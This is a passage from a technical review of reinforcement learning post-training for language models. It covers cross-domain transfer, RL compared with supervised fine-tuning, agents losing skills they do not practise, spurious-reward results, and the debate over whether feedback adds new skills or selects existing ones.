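The final logic score was 87.3% in the best training order and 63.8% in the worst. Logic came last in the worst order, so forgetting can't explain the low score. The average fell from 84.5% when logic came first to 79.6% when it came in the middle and 69.9% when it came last, so earlier training seems to have made logic harder to learn. One possible cause is that RL without a KL penalty narrows the range of answers a model tries, leaving fewer for the next stage of training to reinforce. Yang and colleagues didn't test this explanation and offer no detailed mechanism.

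The drop in science scores after training on mathematics is more like ordinary forgetting, and it appeared repeatedly. Another six sequences used puzzles in place of logic. Across all twelve sequences, the final science score was between 26.3% and 32.4% when mathematics came after science, and between 35.9% and 39.4% when mathematics came before it. Some of these runs may share their early stages, so they aren't twelve independent tests, but the two ranges don't overlap. It is unclear what the model lost. The answer to a science question is a letter, while the answer to most mathematics problems is a number or an expression, so a model just trained on mathematics might know the science and still answer in the wrong form.

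### Six domains and the pretraining explanation

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with their Guru dataset. They trained Qwen2.5 base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from each of six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic, tables and simulation (working out what a program does without running it). The models improved at mathematics, code and science after training on other domains, but improved at logic, simulation and tables mainly after training on problems from the same domain. The pattern was much the same at both sizes.

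To limit the answer-format problem, the team continued each run until accuracy levelled off, so that every model had time to learn the required form. They also included the larger model because it follows instructions better from the start. These precautions make comparisons between the trained models fairer, but the models' gains over the base model still include whatever they learned about answer format.

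Training on other domains raised scores on easy mathematics and programming tests much more than on two harder ones, AIME 2024 (mathematics) and LiveCodeBench (programming). The difficulty of the *training* problems also mattered. When the team replaced a full range of mathematics problems with mainly hard ones, the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME score rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but its score on HumanEval, a test of short Python functions, fell from 82.3% to 73.1%. These are the best scores within 200 steps. HumanEval accuracy collapsed after about 100 steps of training on the hard problems, so a developer who kept training to improve mathematics would have seen a larger drop in HumanEval accuracy. For the main transfer results, the team likewise reported the checkpoint from each run with the highest average score across 13 tests, which tends to hide damage late in training.

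Both teams suspect that pretraining explains the pattern. It may teach a model enough mathematics, code and science for almost any reward to elicit that knowledge, but include so few knights-and-knaves problems that the model must learn them from direct practice. This explanation fits the results and the earlier argument that RL mostly makes rare successes frequent, but neither team measured how much of each domain the pretraining data contained. In the Guru experiments, training on other domains helped least on the tests where the base model scored lowest, so difficulty alone could produce much of the pattern.

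Another transfer table fits this explanation less well. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compares specialists in four domains by calculating the accuracy that statistical theory can guarantee for each. Nine of the twelve cross-domain pairs improved on the base model. Training on mathematics helped the other domains most, with a gain of 25.9 points in general reasoning, but training on those domains left mathematics unchanged or made it worse. If heavy pretraining were enough to make a skill respond to any feedback, mathematics should have gained here as it did for Yang. How much room a model has to improve at mathematics when RL starts probably matters as well.

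### RL and imitation on the same mathematics

SFT can also train a model on one domain, so these experiments need a comparison to show whether the transfer is due to RL. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, first tested more than 20 released reasoning models. They divided the benchmarks into mathematics, other reasoning and non-reasoning tasks. For each benchmark, they divided the gain in score by the score before training. They then averaged these relative gains within each group and compared the averages:

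$$\text{transferability index}=100\times\frac{\text{average relative gain in the other group}}{\text{average relative gain in mathematics}}.$$

Models trained with RL consistently had a higher index than SFT models, many of which had a negative index on non-reasoning tasks. But released models differ in data, size and starting point, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 47,000 mathematics problems, once with GRPO and once with SFT on correct solutions from a larger model that reasoned at length.

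| Test | Before | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| CoQA (reading comprehension) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

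The two models made similar gains on these mathematics tests, so the comparison is fairer than it would be if SFT had learned much more than RL. RL improved every other score in the table, while SFT lowered four of them, some severely. In one example, a user asked for a resignation email with a title in double angle brackets. The SFT model's response used many tokens carried over from mathematics, such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", that the base model would have ranked lower.

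Answer format complicates this result too. HaluEval requires yes-or-no judgements, so a score of 2.3% is far below guessing and must mostly reflect answers that the software couldn't read. On ACPBench, which tests planning, Huan's model rose from 10.7% to 65.4% after training on mathematics, but most of that 55-point gain probably wasn't better planning. The same base model scored 54.3% in the experiments on strategies by Cheng, Huang and colleagues, and their RL version reached 66.1%, nearly the same as Huan's.

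The index is especially sensitive to such cases because it divides by the starting score. A second SFT model, trained on shorter solutions, barely improved at mathematics but had an index of 741.5 for other reasoning, nine times that of the RL model. Nearly all of its gain in other reasoning came from ACPBench, and dividing by its small gain in mathematics raised the index further. The individual scores are more informative than the index.

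The best-known claim about the two methods comes from Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on a card game where the player combines four numbers to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. RL raised success under the new rule from 11.5% to 15.0%, while SFT lowered it to 3.4%. In a navigation task, the models learned to give directions by compass point and then had to use left and right. RL raised accuracy per step from 80.8% to 91.8%, and SFT lowered it to 1.3%. Both tests used new versions of a task the model had practised, so they give little evidence about transfer from, for example, mathematics to programming.

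According to later work, much of SFT's failure came from how researchers trained the models. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, found that models trained on one fixed instruction kept following it when given a different one. When the training examples included varied instructions and worked reasoning, SFT matched or beat RL on their tests.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, reproduced the weak transfer that Huan found by training Qwen3-14B-Base for one pass through 20,480 long mathematics solutions. When they continued for eight passes, scores outside mathematics dipped, then recovered and ended above the base model's, with GPQA-Diamond rising from 44.1% to 63.3% and LiveCodeBench from 37.5% to 55.1%. The number of passes mattered more than the number of examples. With 640 updates each, training on 2,500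 solutions eight times gave 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 46.8% for training on 20,000 solutions once.

The content of the examples mattered too. Training on lower-quality mathematics solutions reduced the LiveCodeBench score to 20.4%. Training on long solutions to Countdown, a number game much like Chu's card game, raised the GPQA-Diamond score to 53.0%, perhaps because they demonstrate checking and backtracking. Weaker models gained less, and some got worse. Ren and colleagues didn't train an RL model for comparison, so their results show that SFT can transfer, but not that it transfers as well as RL. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) also suggests that unfavourable training conditions may explain many of SFT's poor results.

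### Agents mostly lose skills they don't practise

Experiments with agents are less encouraging for RL. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in four simulated environments. In ALFWorld the agent does household chores, in WebShop it looks for a product that meets a request, in SciWorld it carries out laboratory tasks, and in Sokoban it pushes a box to a target on a grid. The model almost never succeeded in SciWorld at first, so the team used SFT to train it on expert demonstrations from SciWorld and on its own attempts in ALFWorld and WebShop. They then ran 150 steps of GRPO in one environment at a time. The table shows success rates in per cent, averaged over the last four checkpoints and three repetitions.

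| RL environment | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

Every score outside the training environment fell, despite a small KL penalty. The drops varied in size, and surface resemblance between environments didn't predict them. SciWorld is in effect a harder version of ALFWorld, but training on ALFWorld lowered SciWorld scores more than training on Sokoban's abstract grid did.

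Liu and colleagues identify two features of training environments that are associated with smaller losses of other skills. *State information richness* is how much text the agent must read at each step, measured in characters. *Planning complexity* is how long a task takes, measured as the average number of steps, with each failure counted as 50. Training on Sokoban (3,114 characters and 44.0 steps) or SciWorld (2,851 and 43.5) preserved other skills best. WebShop has long descriptions but takes only 33.9 steps, and ALFWorld takes 42.0 steps but has only 1,572 characters per step.

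Four environments are too few to establish such a rule, as the team acknowledges, and ALFWorld's tasks are barely shorter than SciWorld's. Another possible explanation is that agents forget more when they learn more in training. To test this, the team trained an agent on Sokoban for 300 steps, until it had improved there by more than the 60.6 points the ALFWorld agent had gained on ALFWorld. The Sokoban agent still outscored the ALFWorld agent at shopping, 36.9% to 30.5%, but no longer did better in SciWorld.

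The team got better evidence about the amount of text by adding irrelevant details to half of the training episodes without changing the task. These included the colour of a wall and a monitor displaying a shopping page. For the agent trained on WebShop, the additions raised success in ALFWorld from 17.0% to 25.8%, above the agent's score before RL, and raised the other two scores by about 2 to 3 points. Agents trained on ALFWorld or Sokoban benefited much less. The added text may help because the agent has to learn what to ignore, in which case length itself isn't the cause.

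Reasoning in words before each action also helped preserve skills the agent wasn't practising. An agent trained on ALFWorld with this reasoning succeeded in 30.5% of WebShop tasks, compared with 1.0% for an agent trained without it. When the SFT stage was skipped, leaving out the reasoning raised the ALFWorld score slightly, from 73% to 77%, but cut the WebShop score from 15.2% to 0.8%, so a developer who tested only on ALFWorld would have chosen the agent that did worse on other tasks.

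The SFT stage reduced how much performance the model lost in the environments its examples covered. After RL on Sokoban, WebShop success fell from 38.3% to 34.0% in the model with SFT, but from 34.4% to 15.0% in the model without it. The effect reversed for Sokoban, which the examples didn't cover. After RL on WebShop, Sokoban success fell from 14.1% to 9.0% with SFT and hardly changed without it.

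### Bargaining skills and shared tactics

In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested transfer between kinds of negotiation, using a method they call SocialRL. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with PPO in six games: two about dividing items (Deal-or-No-Deal and CaSiNo), two about haggling over a price (Craigslist and Marketplace), one about agreeing on a job contract, and one about finding a meeting time. The reward runs from 0 to 1 and measures how good the final deal is for the person the agent represents.

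| Trained on | Deal-or-No-Deal | CaSiNo | Craigslist | Job contract | Calendar | Marketplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Deal-or-No-Deal | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| CaSiNo | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Craigslist | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| Job contract | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
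| Calendar | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.17 |
| Marketplace | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.84 |

Transfer was far larger between the two price games than between any other pair. Training on Craigslist raised the Marketplace score by 0.317, and training on Marketplace raised the Craigslist score by 0.184. Both games reward the agent for the share of the price range it wins, so tactics learned in one, such as opening with a low offer as the buyer, also work in the other. The item-dividing games also resemble each other, but their effects on each other are only about as large as the measurement error.

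Hua and colleagues started both price specialists with SFT, because PPO alone failed to teach the base model to bargain on Craigslist. The transfer may therefore come partly from the imitated examples. It was also narrow, since apart from the gain on Marketplace, the Craigslist specialist was slightly worse than the untrained model on average. The Marketplace specialist had the highest score of all in its own game but did worse in all four games that weren't about price. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) warns that a domain that a model learns easily can be too narrow to help it elsewhere. Calendar training did more harm, lowering the Craigslist score by 0.151 and the job contract score by 0.168.

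Training order mattered here as well. The team trained single models on all six games in turn, starting from the same SFT model. The final model averaged 0.627 when the team used the transfer results to choose the order, with Calendar first, and 0.562 in an order designed to be bad, with Calendar last. In the better order, Calendar improved further during the two item-dividing stages and finished at 0.742, well above the Calendar specialist's 0.540. The job contract, which came last, reached 0.538, against 0.594 for its specialist. As with logic in Yang's experiment, training on a domain last didn't guarantee the best result in it.

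### Why some models gain and others lose

In all these experiments, training on one domain affected others unevenly, and the effect often depended on which domain was used for training and which for testing. The two most promising predictors of transfer are rich pretraining in the tested domain and tactics that work in both tasks. But the overall results differ between studies. All 12 cross-domain scores rose in Yang's table, compared with 13 of 30 in the SocialRL table and none of 12 in the agent table.

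Instruction training before RL may explain part of this, as well as some of the difference between Qwen and Gemma. Yang and colleagues began with a base model, which could still gain on every test by learning to give a usable answer, while the other two teams began with instruction-trained models. The tasks also differ. An agent has to learn the particular actions of each environment, and these may transfer less than written reasoning. None of the teams produced the same transfer table from both the base and instruction-trained versions of one model, which would be necessary to separate the two explanations.

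The range of models is also narrow. The largest has 32 billion parameters, and most belong to the Qwen family, whose pretraining included a great deal of mathematics. In the experiments by Cheng, Huang and colleagues, the same mathematics training often moved Qwen's and Gemma's scores in opposite directions, so results from one model may be wrong even about whether training helps or hurts another. Most of the runs lasted a few hundred steps at most, compared with 10,400 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Scores sometimes changed direction even within these short runs, as the HumanEval score did during training on hard mathematics, so extrapolating the curves to a run thirty times as long would be unreliable.

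## Experiments on whether feedback adds skills or selects existing ones

When RL raises a score, the model may have learned something new, or it may now do reliably what it used to do only occasionally. Most transfer experiments can't distinguish these cases, because they measure accuracy with a single attempt per problem. To find out, some researchers sample released models hundreds of times on each problem. Others pretrain small models themselves, so they know what the models could have learned before RL.

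According to the selection view, which researchers often call sharpening, RL only makes the model more likely to give correct answers that the base model already gives occasionally. With enough attempts, the base model would solve every problem that the trained model solves. According to the expansion view, RL creates new abilities, so the trained model can solve problems that the base model never solves, however many attempts it gets.

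Both views need a limit on the number of attempts, because a language model gives every string of tokens some probability above zero. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) concedes that with astronomically many attempts, even random tokens would include a correct solution. In practice, "the base model can't solve this" means that it failed on every one of a set number of attempts, usually between 128 and 1,024. If a model fails 1,024 times, its success rate is probably below 0.3%, but the test can't distinguish a rate of 0.1% from one in a billion.

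### How accuracy can rise while coverage falls

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.02. After RL, the model always solves the first and never solves the second. The table shows the average chance of solving a problem at least once.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
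| 4 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 0.997 | 0.50 |

The trained model is better for a user who wants one answer, but the base model is better for a user who can check four or more. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes falling coverage to RL raising the success rate on some problems and lowering it on others. It helps to look at individual problems as well as the average, which can hide such changes. For example, if RL made one problem solvable and another unsolvable, pass@256 would stay the same.

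### Sampling studies of released models

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and problems that include images. The RL models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its RL version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

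The team also trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection. The table shows scores in per cent.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
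| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Over the first 150 steps, accuracy on the test problems rose by 15 points and coverage fell by less than one point. Over the next 300 steps, accuracy rose by only 3 more points, while coverage fell by more than 4. Much of the lost coverage therefore came from continuing to train on the same 2,000 problems after most of the accuracy gain.

Comparing which problems each model solved shows little sign that RL adds new abilities. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. An RL version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a block of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the RL version solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed. Lucky guesses don't explain the base models' coverage, at least on easier mathematics. The researchers read the base model's answers to the hardest school-level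 problems it had solved, and 24 of the 25 problems had at least one answer with valid reasoning.

Yue and colleagues make the stronger claim that the base model already contains all the reasoning paths of the RL model. Their evidence is perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model, based on the average log-probability of its tokens. The RL model's answers had about the same perplexity under the base model as the base model's own likelier answers. But this test used only two problems, and an average can hide a very improbable token that the answer depends on. If one token in a 1,000-token answer has a probability of one in a million, it raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%, although the base model would almost never write that answer.

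Less varied output explains only part of the lost coverage. Yue and colleagues raised the sampling temperature of an RL model until its output was as random as the base model's, but its coverage was still lower. Adding a small KL penalty, which should keep the model close to its earlier behaviour, left accuracy about the same but surprisingly reduced pass@128 considerably. In contrast, a model trained on solutions written by the stronger DeepSeek-R1 had better coverage than its base model at every number of attempts. Post-training can therefore expand coverage when the training data contain solutions from outside the model.

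### Longer runs, larger models and help from a teacher

In *ProRL*, Mingjie Liu and colleagues (2025) replied to the selection view. According to the summary of *ProRL* in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026), prolonged RL can enable a model to solve some problems that the base model failed even with extensive sampling. Duration can't be the only factor, since coverage fell steadily during Yue's longest run. But Cheng, Huang and colleagues found that coverage rose on planning puzzles after RL on mathematics.

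*Ring-Zero* (2026) reports that when a trillion-parameter model was trained, pass@1024 at first rose along with pass@1, then levelled off while pass@1 kept climbing. The paper describes the early phase both as expanding the model's reasoning boundary and as unlocking "latent capabilities", so the same curve can be evidence that feedback adds skills or that it selects existing ones, depending on what counts as an ability.

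A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from problems on which every rollout fails. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They sampled the model 256 times on each training problem and selected ten problems it rarely solved and ten it never solved. They trained it on a teacher's solutions to these 20 problems, then ran ordinary GRPO on a wider set, and went through the whole cycle three times. This raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points across five models and three mathematics tests, whereas ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5.

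Before training, there were 538 cases in which one of the five models failed a problem in all 256 attempts. After training, the models solved 226 of these but newly failed in 38 other cases, more than half of which came from the Llama model. The gain in coverage is substantial, but RL may not have caused it. The main comparison doesn't include a model that received the teacher's solutions without RL, and Yue's results suggest that such solutions can expand coverage by themselves.

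The starting scores are also suspiciously low. Qwen2.5-7B solved 17.7% of MATH500 with one attempt in Cai's tests and 34.5% in Yue's. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model learning to finish its answers or put them in the required format.

### How many of the base model's decisions need to change

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, asked how little of an RL model's output is enough to reproduce its gain. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then generated answers with the base model, comparing the two models' most likely next tokens at each step. When the tokens differed, the researchers used the RL model's choice. Otherwise they sampled from the base model.

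| How the answer was written | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0% |
| Base model, with "Alright" as the first word | 13.2% |
| The same opening, plus the base model's own top choice wherever the models disagreed | 14.7% |
| Base model, with the RL model's choice wherever they disagreed | 18.4% |
| RL model alone | 19.3% |

The RL model supplied about 4% of the tokens, and these recovered 90.5% of the gain (95% confidence interval 77% to 109%). The word "Alright", which the RL model usually wrote first, recovered 35% on its own. The base model wrote everything after that word, so this part of the gain must come from abilities it already had.

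The later choices are harder to classify. RL models often write "Wait" before checking their work, but forcing the base model to write it at fixed points lowered accuracy to 4.5%. In successful answers to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts, about three quarters of the RL model's insertions were ordinary content words. RL had apparently taught the model which word to choose at a particular point, and no simple rule that the team tried could do the same. The 4% share amounts to roughly 250 borrowed choices per answer, since the combined answers averaged about 6,200 tokens.

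Zhang and colleagues also tested whether RL just makes the model more confident in answers it already favours. They sampled whole answers in proportion to the fourth power of their original probability, which makes likely answers even likelier. On MATH500, this raised accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, while RL reached 84.4%. On AIME, it brought no consistent gain. These results count against a simple version of sharpening, in which RL amplifies whatever is most probable. They don't rule out selection, because a reward can favour correct answers that were originally uncommon.

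With 256 attempts per problem, the base and RL models each solved about 61% of the AIME problems, and the combination solved 67.5%. Its lead over the RL model is probably real, but its lead over the base model could be due to chance. At least in this case, most of the accuracy gained from RL didn't require the RL model's loss of variety, although running two models for every token takes a lot of compute.

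### Random rewards, wrong rewards and a single example

If RL mostly brings out existing abilities, a poor reward might work almost as well as a good one. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward and measured the gains on MATH500.

| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of the model's own answers | 27.1 |
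| The correct answer, with only one training problem | 26.0 |
| An incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Chance alone | 21.4 |
| An answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Yiping Wang and colleagues (2025) developed the method that trains on one problem. A single problem can't teach the algebra, geometry and probability that MATH500 tests, so the model must have known most of this already. The random reward is harder to explain because it contains no information about which answers are right, so the increases and decreases it makes to an answer's probability should cancel out on average.

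*Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain from random rewards to GRPO's clipping. With a limit of 0.2, clipping restrains a token once its probability has risen by 20%. This holds back rare tokens, but a token with a probability of 0.9 would have to reach 1.08, which is impossible, so clipping never stops its rise. Over several updates on the same batch, random rewards can therefore strengthen behaviours that are already common. One such behaviour in this model was reasoning in program code, which tended to go with correct answers. According to Interconnects' commentary on the paper, *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, about 65% of answers contained such code before training with spurious rewards and over 90% did afterwards.

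The same rewards often failed to help Llama and OLMo models. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) suggests instead that Qwen improved because test problems had leaked into its pretraining data. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest of a MATH500 problem from its first 60% in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a new benchmark that couldn't have leaked, only correct rewards produced stable gains.

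This is convincing evidence that Qwen had seen many of the test problems, but weaker evidence that the leak caused the gains from random rewards. The fresh benchmark also had different problems, and reasoning in code may have helped less on them. The review gives a third explanation, that strong models benefit from random rewards because they are already right so often. On this account, clipping is too weak to carry a signal, and some models outside the Qwen family improve too. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also tests for contamination, using training data not among Qwen's listed sources.

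A poor starting score may also exaggerate the gain. *Reasoning or Memorization?* reports that Qwen's official chat format, the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply, made the base model much worse at mathematics. Any training that overcomes this problem will look like an improvement in reasoning. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly criticise several RL papers, including *Spurious Rewards*. They argue that RL should at least beat the improvement from putting a few worked examples in the prompt, which requires no training.

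The prompts used in training can matter even when the reward is random. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens, once with an instruction to solve a maths problem before each string and once without it. The two runs ended with sharply different accuracy. The researchers suggest that the instruction prompts the model to behave as if it were doing mathematics, and that some of the random updates reinforce this behaviour.

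These results weaken many claims about what models learn from RL. A gain on a Qwen model doesn't show that the model learned the rewarded skill from RL unless a random reward produces a clearly smaller gain. Most of the transfer experiments used Qwen models, and few included that comparison.

### Experiments with known pretraining

Researchers can avoid arguments about leaked test questions by choosing the pretraining data themselves. An early study that did this, *Echo Chamber* (2025) by Zhao, Meterez and colleagues, supported the view that feedback selects existing skills. Cai and colleagues cite it as evidence that RL can amplify behaviours the model had already learned.

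*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL* (2025) used synthetic reasoning tasks and checked the reasoning as well as the answers. Post-training produced genuine improvements only if pretraining had already taught the model the basic operations. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that fine-tuning couldn't add missing retrieval and reasoning skills unless it lasted about as long as pretraining. The researchers recommend including reasoning examples in the pretraining data from early on.

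Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess, where software can check every move. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, used SFT to teach them to write out possible continuations, and then trained them on chess puzzles with GRPO. A model earned a reward only if it found every move of the solution. RL consistently raised pass@1, but pass@16 stayed nearly flat or fell slightly for all but the smallest models in the comparison.

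The team compared the probability of each legal move before and after RL. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three. It also strengthened some wrong moves, which helps explain why coverage hardly changed.

Shen, Li and colleagues describe these promoted moves as "nearly absent" before RL, but 5% is a generous threshold for that description. A model that picks a move 5% of the time will, more often than not, pick it at least once in 16 attempts. Promoting such moves is therefore selection in the sense used here. It isn't uniform sharpening, though, because raising all the old probabilities to the same power fit the new ones only moderately well.

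Pretraining also strongly affected how much RL helped. Models that predicted human games better before post-training solved puzzles better after the same amount of RL, and models pretrained on more games improved faster. The team found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model they trained on mathematics.

### Learning the steps and solving the chain

The best argument that feedback adds skills comes from tasks with several steps. If a model performs each of five steps correctly with probability 0.3, and the steps are independent, it completes the whole chain with probability $0.3^5\approx0.0024$. If RL raises the rate for each step to 0.7, the probability of completing the chain rises to $0.7^5\approx0.168$, a 69-fold increase, although each step is only about twice as reliable.

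Wang and colleagues tested this idea on invented systems of algebra, which are unlikely to appear in pretraining data. In one system, a state is three letters, and combining two states means adding the alphabet positions of their corresponding letters, starting from A = 0 and wrapping round after Z. Combining A, C, Z with B, B, C gives B, D, B. The team trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with GRPO on single operations and tested them on chains of two to five.

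The base models failed some chains in all 128 attempts. After RL, the models solved 22.6% of these at least one time in eight, and their average success rate on those they solved was about 60%. The success rate on whole chains closely tracked the product of the success rates on individual steps, as the calculation predicts. Practice on the steps was enough to teach these models the chains, although Llama and Gemma got worse at some single operations they had mastered.

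In other experiments, learning individual skills wasn't enough for models to use them together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) compared RL on single operations with RL on sequences of operations, using data structures such as arrays and search trees, and found that training on single operations didn't adequately teach the models to combine them. *Select and Improve* (2026) tested models on chains of problems in which each answer fed into the next. After SFT that included chains of two problems, RL improved performance on chains of three to five. Without any chains in the SFT data, RL brought no improvement, even though the models could solve the individual problems.

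This conflicts with an experiment by Yuan and colleagues (2025) that Qu describes. Their models first learned individual functions such as $f$ and $g$, and RL then taught them to calculate $f(g(x))$, which the earlier training had not included. The results may differ because some models could combine functions by chance more often than others when RL began. In Qu's own string puzzles, RL without worked examples succeeded only in the one model that already solved a few training problems. Wang's tasks may also have been unusually favourable, because each chain repeats one kind of operation, while operations on a search tree can affect one another.

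### New shortcuts in an artificial grammar

Abdulsalam and colleagues designed an experiment in which they could check every step a model wrote. They used an artificial grammar with 20 symbols, each of which can expand into certain longer strings. If b can become dff, for example, a model may also contract dff back to b. They pretrained a small model from scratch on random sequences of such steps, one rule at a time. They then trained it with GRPO to reduce a long string to a single target symbol.

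The model had to finish within 256 tokens, which was too few to solve the harder problems by applying one rule at a time. The pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After RL, the model could solve problems from these groups within 16 attempts.

The model did this by combining rules. If ae contracts to c and bc contracts to a, then bae contracts to a in two steps, and the trained model learned to write these as a single step. No combined steps appeared in the pretraining data. Early in RL, the model mostly got better at applying single rules. Combined steps began to spread after about 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered single-rule steps after about 12,500.

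The reward checked only the format and the final symbol, so the model could also have learned invalid shortcuts. Abdulsalam and colleagues found many of these in a model trained by SFT on its own successful answers. GRPO avoided most of them because it also learns from failures. Suppose two of eight rollouts succeed, so that each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58, and an invalid shortcut appears in one success and four failures. SFT trains the model to copy the shortcut because it uses only the successful answers. In GRPO, the shortcut's total advantage is $1.73-4\times0.58\approx-0.58$, so training makes it less likely.

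The combined steps also appeared earlier and more often when the pretraining data contained longer runs of contractions. The team then pretrained a model on a control dataset with the same overall share of contractions but fewer runs of them, and RL on this model produced far fewer combined steps. The model therefore needed practice in applying the rules one after another, as well as frequent exposure to each rule.

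To check that the result wasn't limited to a tiny model, the team trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits. After SFT taught it to remove one gate at a time, it rarely solved the circuits that required shortcuts, even with 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 circuits at four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts per circuit. On seven of nine circuits, it also correctly applied one type of shortcut that training had never required.

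These results are hard to explain if RL only selected complete solutions that the models already produced. However, much of the difficulty came from the length limit. With more tokens, the starting models might have solved some of the same problems one step at a time. RL taught them a shorter method, but it may not have enabled them to solve a kind of problem they couldn't solve before.

### Why the two sets of results are compatible

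Much of the dispute depends on whether one counts steps or whole solutions. In the five-step example, RL only makes existing steps more reliable, which sounds like selection. But the base model completes all five steps so rarely that the trained model seems to have a new ability. With 128 attempts, the base model has a 27% chance of succeeding at least once, so a researcher would usually conclude that it can't solve the problem. With 1,024 attempts, the chance is 92%, and the researcher would probably conclude that RL had only selected an existing solution.

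With ten steps instead of five, the base model would have a 0.6% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024 attempts, while the trained model would succeed in about one attempt in 35. RL would have had the same effect on each step, but the sampling test's result would now look like evidence that RL adds skills.

The choice of test problems affects the result in a similar way. In Yue's experiments, Qwen2.5-7B solved 96.2% of MATH500 with 256 attempts before any RL, so training could raise coverage by less than four points but could lower it by much more. Abdulsalam and colleagues instead created problems that the starting model could hardly ever solve in the space allowed. Yue's design is good at detecting lost coverage and Abdulsalam's at detecting new combinations, and both effects can occur in the same training run.

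Sampling studies test the models and benchmarks that people use, but they can't show that an ability was absent. They also can't show where it came from, because few outsiders know exactly what was in the pretraining data. Experiments with known pretraining data can trace an ability to its parts, but their tasks have short lists of exact rules and a clear test of whether each step is valid. Writing a persuasive letter or planning a research project has no agreed list of steps, and a model's pretraining data probably include many examples of the steps already combined. The circuit experiment is closer to ordinary language models, but it used artificial problems and taught the basic operations by SFT just before RL.

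## What changes inside a model trained on feedback

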